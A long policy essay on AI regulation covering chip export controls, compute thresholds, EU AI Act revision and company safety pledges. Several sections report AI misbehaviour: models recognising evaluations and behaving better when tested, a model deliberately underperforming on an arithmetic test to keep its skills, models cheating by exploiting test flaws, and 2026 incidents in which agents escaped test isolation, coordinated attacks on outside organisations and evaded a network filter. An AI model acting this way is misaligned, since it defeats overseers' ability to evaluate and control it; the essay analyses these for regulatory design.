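This looks like the cycle Kane described in banking, except that Nvidia had no need to hide anything, because it complied with the numerical limits BIS published. BIS could not directly measure how useful a chip was for AI, so it set limits on a proxy, and each version of the proxy left out part of what made a chip useful.

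### From fixed limits to case-by-case licences

The government then began to loosen the controls. It cleared the H20 for sale again in the summer of 2025, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, whose processing power score of about 16,000 is more than three times the 2023 limit. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips.

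In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the country, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said export controls should evolve with technology. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

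Both arguments are reasonable, but the new system has two weaknesses the old limits did not have. A company can lobby over every application, and the government earns money from each sale it approves, which could bias the agency deciding whether the sale is safe.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved over 879,000. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). Mast claims that Nvidia asked to sell through companies that may be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)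 reports.

Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres, because by then China was restricting them too. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and it reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips that month and gave no reason.

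### Smuggling, renting and doing more with less

Smuggling is another way for Chinese companies to get computing power. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court cases, market listings and interviews with traders.

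CNA reports that by October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. The high price suggests that smugglers couldn't meet demand. But the increase doesn't show that enforcement had improved, because demand for AI was also growing quickly.

Renting chips in another country may have been the larger gap, and it was legal for years. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised companies that providing computing capacity as a service was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

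In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing power. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.

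The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and similar chips to China in its latest quarter, or about $10 billion a year at that rate. If Jefferies is right, the rule affects at least four times as much business as the licensed sales politicians had been arguing about. The forecast is only a rough guide to how much Chinese customers were renting, since it covers everything in the rule. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

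A court might also reject the rule. BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's lawyers infer that BIS thought it needed one. If so, a company could argue that BIS still lacks the power.

Chinese developers also learned to do more with the chips they had. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had built to fit the first rule. DeepSeek's engineers designed the training so that the H800's slower connections delayed it less. The final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at ordinary rental prices, excluding all earlier experiments.

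The controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to use computation more efficiently, but they don't fully explain its gains. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, and most of that period came before any controls. American companies can copy DeepSeek's published methods and apply them to more and better chips, so efficiency gains help China reach a particular capability sooner but do much less to help it overtake the United States.

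China's government responded in October 2025 by announcing broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks, China and the United States had each suspended some of their restrictions for a year. After the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry promised further countermeasures without specifying them. The government has also supported Chinese chipmakers. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far below demand, but he runs the US chip controls and so has a reason to say they are working.

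Chinese companies have meanwhile gone back to buying chips that fall just within the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with the rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The controls have made computing in China scarcer and more expensive, as the price of an H200 server shows, but they have not stopped determined buyers from getting a good deal of it, and Beijing itself has caused some of the present scarcity.

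### Counting the computation that trains a model

Several laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For an ordinary language model, researchers estimate this with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word × words of training data

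The formula counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's older GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, yet DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well on many standard tests.

If better methods halve the computation needed to train a model to a given capability every eight months, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as much two years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch and avoid the extra duties. Developers can also reduce training computation by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model work longer on each question after training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI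 used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model below a threshold to avoid a legal duty. DeepSeek and OpenAI both had good reasons to save computation that were unrelated to the law. DeepSeek was short of chips, and OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training than from a bigger first stage. If avoidance were common, unusually many models should fall just below 10²⁵ operations and few just above. Researchers can't check this well because the leading American developers have largely stopped publishing their computation figures.

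California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited a similar concern in vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

### Staying outside the EU's AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort the ways a firm might reduce its duties under the AI Act into three levels, according to how much of the Act already applies to the firm's activities. A firm may first try to keep an activity outside the Act's scope. If that fails, it may try to qualify for an exemption, and if it can't, it may try to stay out of the categories with the heaviest duties. At each level, the firm can change its organisation, such as which company in a group offers the product, or the technology itself.

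The sorting shows legislators where an amendment would help. Rewriting the list of high-risk uses would not affect a firm that has arranged to be outside the Act, and widening the Act's scope would not tighten a generous exemption. But the sorting only describes possible routes, and nobody has counted how many firms have taken each one.

Exemptions for open-source models are a good example because "open" is a matter of degree. A developer may publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret or forbid some commercial uses. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a number between 0 and 1, and the regulator sets the threshold for the exemption. A developer that stays below the threshold pays a penalty representing the cost of full compliance.

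Suppose a developer would earn 10 from releasing a model with an openness of 0.5, 8 at 0.7 and 5 at 0.9, and that compliance costs 3 unless the model is open enough to be exempt. If the exemption begins at 0.7, the developer opens the model to exactly 0.7 and earns 8, because staying at 0.5 would leave only 7 after compliance. If the exemption begins at 0.9 instead, the developer chooses 0.5 and keeps 7 rather than earning 5, so the stricter definition produces a less open model. The regulator could still get 0.9 by raising the compliance cost above 5.

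In Qiu and colleagues' theoretical model, the performance of the developer's AI model determines whether the penalty or the definition of openness has more influence. Developers of very capable models generally prefer to keep them closed, since customers will pay to use them as they are. An exemption for openness is therefore likely to have less effect on the models that regulators worry about most.

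### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

Most companies that sell AI products adapt a large model that another company trained, so a regulator has to decide which of the two companies to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Both can improve the product's safety and performance, and they bargain in advance over how to divide the revenue. In their model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule would.

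A simplified example shows how this can happen. Safety is the only quality considered, and the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Customers value safety, so each unit of it in the final product brings in revenue of 8. Adding x units costs a company x². The developer decides how much safety to add first, and then the specialist decides how much more to add.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
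|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Final product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Developer must reach 2.5, final product 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 13.75 | 13.75 |

With no rule, the specialist adds 2 units whatever the developer does, so the developer knows that any safety it leaves out will be missing from the product. The product was already safer than the 3.5 minimum in the second row, but the rule obliges the specialist to make up whatever the developer leaves out, up to that minimum. The developer now adds nothing and leaves all the safety work to the specialist, which stays in business because it still makes a small profit.

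In the third row, both companies have to do their share, and both earn more than they did with no rule. Each would have been willing to do more if it could have relied on the other, and the regulation lets them rely on each other. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment mechanism. Companies therefore have a reason to support a strict rule, as long as it also binds their business partners.

Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings in their model, but it may not hold in real markets. In their example, the effect depends on the assumption that the specialist cannot refuse an unsafe system or buy from another developer. A hospital supplier with five developers to choose from could demand a safer system. The effect is most plausible where a few developers supply everyone, as is roughly the case at the top of the AI market.

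### Refusing to sign, staying away and lobbying

Companies have been more open about their responses to voluntary codes and proposed laws, because they want to persuade people. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models could sign to show that they complied with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and said other parts would harm innovation. Both companies still have to comply with the Act, and where they did not sign the code, they have to show their compliance in some other way.

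Some companies have kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features for the iPhone, saying that EU competition rules might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Meta withheld models that handle both images and text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. These complaints were mainly about competition and privacy law, so they are weak evidence of how companies respond to the AI Act.

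Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps a product out of a market because it can't comply with the rules or because it wants them changed. Its later actions give some indication. Apple brought the features to European iPhones in April 2025, while the competition rules were still in force, so the rules had delayed the features by some months but had not made them impossible to offer.

In the United States, AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that safety rules for advanced AI should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after the legislature made some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower successor that relies mostly on disclosure,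 and Governor Newsom signed it.

Spending has grown since. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It says it wants one national policy instead of differing state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. A company that already does what a law would require loses little by supporting it and may gain if its rivals have to catch up, so a company's support is no more reliable than its opposition as evidence of a law's quality.

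### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause developing more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

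Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that the science of testing had not made clear when a model crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote its first policy.

The first reason may well be right. If a careful company stops and less careful ones carry on, the world may be no safer. But Anthropic's competitors were racing in 2023 too, and the pledge was only going to matter once keeping it became expensive. This is another case of time inconsistency, but here the company was both the regulator and the regulated firm. The new policy at least describes more accurately what Anthropic would do. People who counted on the old policy as a substitute for legislation can no longer do so, and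 Anthropic largely conceded this when it later called for coordinated limits.

### Volkswagen and the models that notice a test

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the standard laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for cheating, drove some of the cars with measuring instruments on board and found emissions far above the limit. They reported their findings in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. By then about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

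AI developers have sometimes prepared for tests in ways that make their products look better. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high rank on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked much lower when it was added later. Meta had disclosed that the entry was experimental, but readers of the ranking would have assumed it was the model they could download.

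A model can also respond to a test without anyone having designed it to. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported training models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. In their tests the training reduced covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and in one experimental training run the share of cases in which they did so rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested than when they did not, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

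Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and 1 per cent of those it classifies as tests.

| Share of test cases the model recognises | Misbehaviour measured in the test | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

At a recognition rate of 20.6 per cent, the test is still a reasonable guide. But a rule forbidding release above 9 per cent would have gone from blocking the model to allowing it, even though its users would see no difference. The true rate could also be higher than the measured one, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

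Models can hide ability as well as bad behaviour. In an experiment that Apollo Research published in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, took an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent, although nobody had instructed it to score badly. This is an example of the ratchet effect. However, the researchers had told the model what a high score would trigger, which a real test would not normally do.

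### When a test result sets off a rule

Cheating in a test can make a model look more capable than it is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. METR did not consider these figures robust.

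The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one. If this measure doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, the gap amounts to a year and a half of progress. If a law required extra security for any model that could handle tasks of 100 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on a scoring decision that lawmakers might never have considered. A developer would have good reason to argue for the lower figure.

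A regulator can decide in advance how to score cheating, which would prevent disputes over the score but leave uncertainty about what the model can do. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in a test as the same skill as writing a program. Neither rule suits every purpose. A regulator worried about cyberattacks, for example, may care more about the model's ability to find flaws than about whether it finished the task.

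Adding a safety margin does not solve this, because the regulator doesn't know whether a score is too high or too low. Recognising a test or hiding an ability lowers a model's score for danger, while exploiting the scorer raises its score for capability. Inflated scores are easier to check. If a model appears to have broken into a practice network, testers can read the record to see whether it did. If it failed, they can't easily tell whether it was unable to or didn't try. Regulators therefore have good grounds to impose a duty when a high score survives such a check, but poor grounds to lift one because of a low score.

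Examining what AI models do in ordinary use is the equivalent of testing Volkswagen's cars on the road. This works well for common faults, but finding rare ones requires a great many records. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can automate much of the reading, but often with another AI model, whose judgement somebody then has to test. This monitoring also begins only after release. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for about six years before the company confessed, and their emissions harmed people's health, but there was still time to fix or scrap the cars. If a model could do irreversible damage in its first week, the regulator has to decide before release, using the tests it has.

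## How AI rules are revised and what a combined regime would contain

When a compute threshold goes out of date, or AI models begin to detect a safety test, the rule that relies on it needs to change. Depending on the rule, a legislature, a regulator or the regulated company itself may make the change, which can take from a day to several years.

### What the EU can change without a new law

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of what they were used for, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, ran on a model with thousands of possible uses, so the model fitted none of the draft's categories. As Reuel and Undheim (2024) explain in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models only because they were still negotiating. If these models had become popular a few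 years later, the Act might hardly have applied to them.

Some parts of the final Act are much easier to change than others. The Commission can amend certain provisions by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Procedure | Evidence the law mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
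| Scope and basic definitions | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | New law | None |
| Compute threshold | Commission | Delegated act, with three to six months for objections | Technical change, such as better algorithms |
| Which individual models pose a systemic risk | Commission, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel | Decision | Criteria such as a model's size, training data and number of users |
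| List of high-risk uses | Commission | Yearly check, then a delegated act | Risk at least equal to that of uses already on the list |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, working with developers and experts | No legislation | New technical standards, among other things |

Under *Article 97*, the European Commission has these delegated powers for five years from August 2024, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. *Article 112* of the Act also requires a wider review by August 2028 and every four years after that.

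Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", although Reuel and Undheim complained that the Act had no provision for updating it. That phrase could justify either raising or lowering the threshold.

If the threshold is meant to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability, it should fall as training methods improve. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, it would drop from 10²⁵ operations to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise with the largest training runs. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computation used in training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the threshold would rise from 10²⁵ to at least 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years, more than a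 hundred times the lower figure.

Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent AI frameworks from the EU, China and the United States and found that none specifies what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. That is a reasonable defence of an open-ended list of risky uses but a weaker one of a numerical threshold, because each developer can argue for the reading of the threshold that exempts it.

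The Commission also cannot change the decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties. A developer therefore has a reason to describe even a large change as an update.

### Eight months to postpone a deadline

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first big revision of the Act, shows how fast the EU can legislate when it wants to. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin six days later.

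The Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Neither reason involved new information about the risks.

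The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards were available, and no later than the same two dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started sooner, but companies help write the standards and would have had some reason to work slowly.

The fixed dates also give companies a way to avoid the high-risk rules. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company with new hiring software almost ready in late 2027 would have good reason to release it in November instead of January. It would then have a reason to avoid major changes, including those that would make the software fairer or safer.

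Companies can also shape the rules when standards are missing. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of an agency that uses AI to look for fraud when no standard limits how many innocent people it may wrongly flag. The developer's documentation then tends to define what the rule means in practice, and the first legal cases are likely to refer to it.

The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a general-purpose image tool also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and it lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards have to reflect the state of the art, so the duty can become stricter without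 an amendment. The phrase "state of the art" works better here than it does for the compute threshold, because better safeguards can only raise the standard.

Future relaxations may be quicker because the final text, published by the Council of the EU, lets the Commission use delegated acts to limit some of the Act's duties where product-safety law already gives equal protection.

### American rules and the White House accord

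California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency define which models a law covers. They cite California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. They think DeepSeek's cheap final training run made that limit obsolete within months. This is slightly overstated, since the biggest developers were still spending far more. They also concede that legislators probably added the cost limit to reassure start-ups, which an agency free to change the number could not do as well.

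New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules, so New York should be able to change some requirements without a new law. Both states mostly require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

Federal rules have changed faster, but mainly by being withdrawn. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to BIS. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

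In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

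On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see which companies miss these deadlines. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

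### Company promises with triggers

The companies' own safety frameworks contain if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must put specified safeguards in place before going further. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" cyber capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

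These triggers work like the price that releases extra carbon permits, except that the company sets the trigger, runs the test and can rewrite both. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its own policy.

SB 53 makes these promises partly enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. In the EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of annual revenue.

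California lets each company decide most of what it promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing more vaguely. A legislature could prevent this by setting a few of the triggers itself. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators use such conditional rules, which would bind a company even after it changed its mind.

### What the incidents of summer 2026 taught

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

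| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents occurs |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents |
| 2 August | The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models begin |
| 24 August | The EU's AI Office sends developers its first formal questions |
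| 6 November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents |

The victim announced the July attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. OpenAI made that connection nine days after the attack began, whereas Anthropic disclosed its incidents at least three months after the first one. A duty to report incidents quickly would not have helped much during those months if Anthropic had not yet noticed the incidents.

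EU officials had trouble getting a full picture even afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies send incident reports but the Commission lacks an overview and has learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said one reason is that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

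California might not have received a report of the break-ins. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer can also be reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A broader definition would have covered the break-ins, but it would also have given officials more reports to sort through.

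The companies acted before any regulator required them to. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic halted external cyber tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported.

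A chatbot query did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, so the wider pause suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious. But the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI decides when the pause ends, whatever the reason for it.

The EU already had binding rules, but it is still working out whether they apply. In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had started enforcing them (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026), but lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act exempts research, and these incidents happened during tests.

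The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission can't close the gap with a delegated act, because the Act's scope is not among the provisions Article 97 lets it amend. The EU would have to pass another law, which took eight months last time.

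The AI Office also has to check what companies tell it. Since August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also has a tool for whistleblowers and a lead scientific adviser to support its testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

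In November, a group of organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Building this capacity seems more urgent than amending rules faster, since an office that doesn't know how many incidents have occurred cannot tell which rule to amend.

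### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on the ability to regulate later. They would hire experts, require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, support independent testing and help developers guard their model weights. Recruiting specialists and setting up secure channels takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious won't have them ready in time.

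Like a moratorium, preparation creates option value, but the technology keeps advancing in the meantime. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of threatening a loss of 100, and that preparation costs 2 and lets a government prevent the whole loss if it acts in time.

| Chance that a prepared government acts in time | Expected loss | Cost of preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 20 | 0 | 20 |
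| 10% | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The case for preparation is strong because it is worth doing if the government has more than a 10 per cent chance of acting in time. But if that chance is low, most of the loss remains even with preparation. By the time the government tries to act, the companies may be too powerful to restrain, as Wansley's argument about entrenched industries suggests.

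Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money. The same reasoning would justify funding two programmes that worked against each other. They also overlook that the scarcest resource may be people who understand AI, and a government can't easily increase their number within a year by spending more.

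They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which a government could turn on its opponents. As a warning, they note that after a contract dispute, the US government appeared to target Anthropic with powers meant for foreign adversaries. The worry is reasonable, but the attack on Hugging Face took three days, and even a well-informed government with no power to stop such an attack could only ask the company to do so. A narrow power to suspend one system for a few weeks, with quick court review, would be harder to abuse than general emergency powers.

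*Evidence-First Regulation* (Wegener, 2026) focuses on what happens after an agency adopts a rule. The agency would separate what it can estimate in advance, what it can learn only by watching the rule in operation, and what depends on values that data cannot settle. It would publish a plan for learning and schedule dates for comparing results with its predictions.

He cites a study of 13 environmental rules in which firms complied in ways the agency had not expected in nearly 70 per cent of cases. An agency that checks only whether firms complied could miss such surprises, but it would remember to look for them if it had a plan written in advance.

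Wegener's review dates are not binding, so agencies could ignore them, much as they seem to have ignored earlier promises to review their rules. If the agency publishes the plan, firms also learn which figures it will watch. The agency could announce what it will measure but choose at random which firms to measure and when.

A third proposal would let private bodies do most of the revising. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose regulatory markets, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator. These regulators could change their methods without new legislation and could pay enough to hire experts. Under a similar plan in California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer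 some protection in court.

In a regulatory market, the obvious strategy for a company is to choose the most lenient private regulator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to prevent this. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied private auditors who checked factories' pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. This remedy gives up some of the competition that regulatory markets are supposed to provide. Winter and Bullock also point out that a capable government office still has to supervise the private regulators.

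### An illustrative regime for AI-enabled cyberattack

The table below combines tools from several of these proposals to address one risk, that AI systems will break into computers on their own or at somebody's request. It is an illustration with invented figures, and no government has tested this combination.

| Part | Example | Likely strategic response | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
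| Fixed floor | Anyone testing AI agents' hacking skills must isolate the test from outside networks and report an escape within three days of discovering it | Call the test something else, or run it abroad | Does not reach foreign developers or people who misuse downloaded models |
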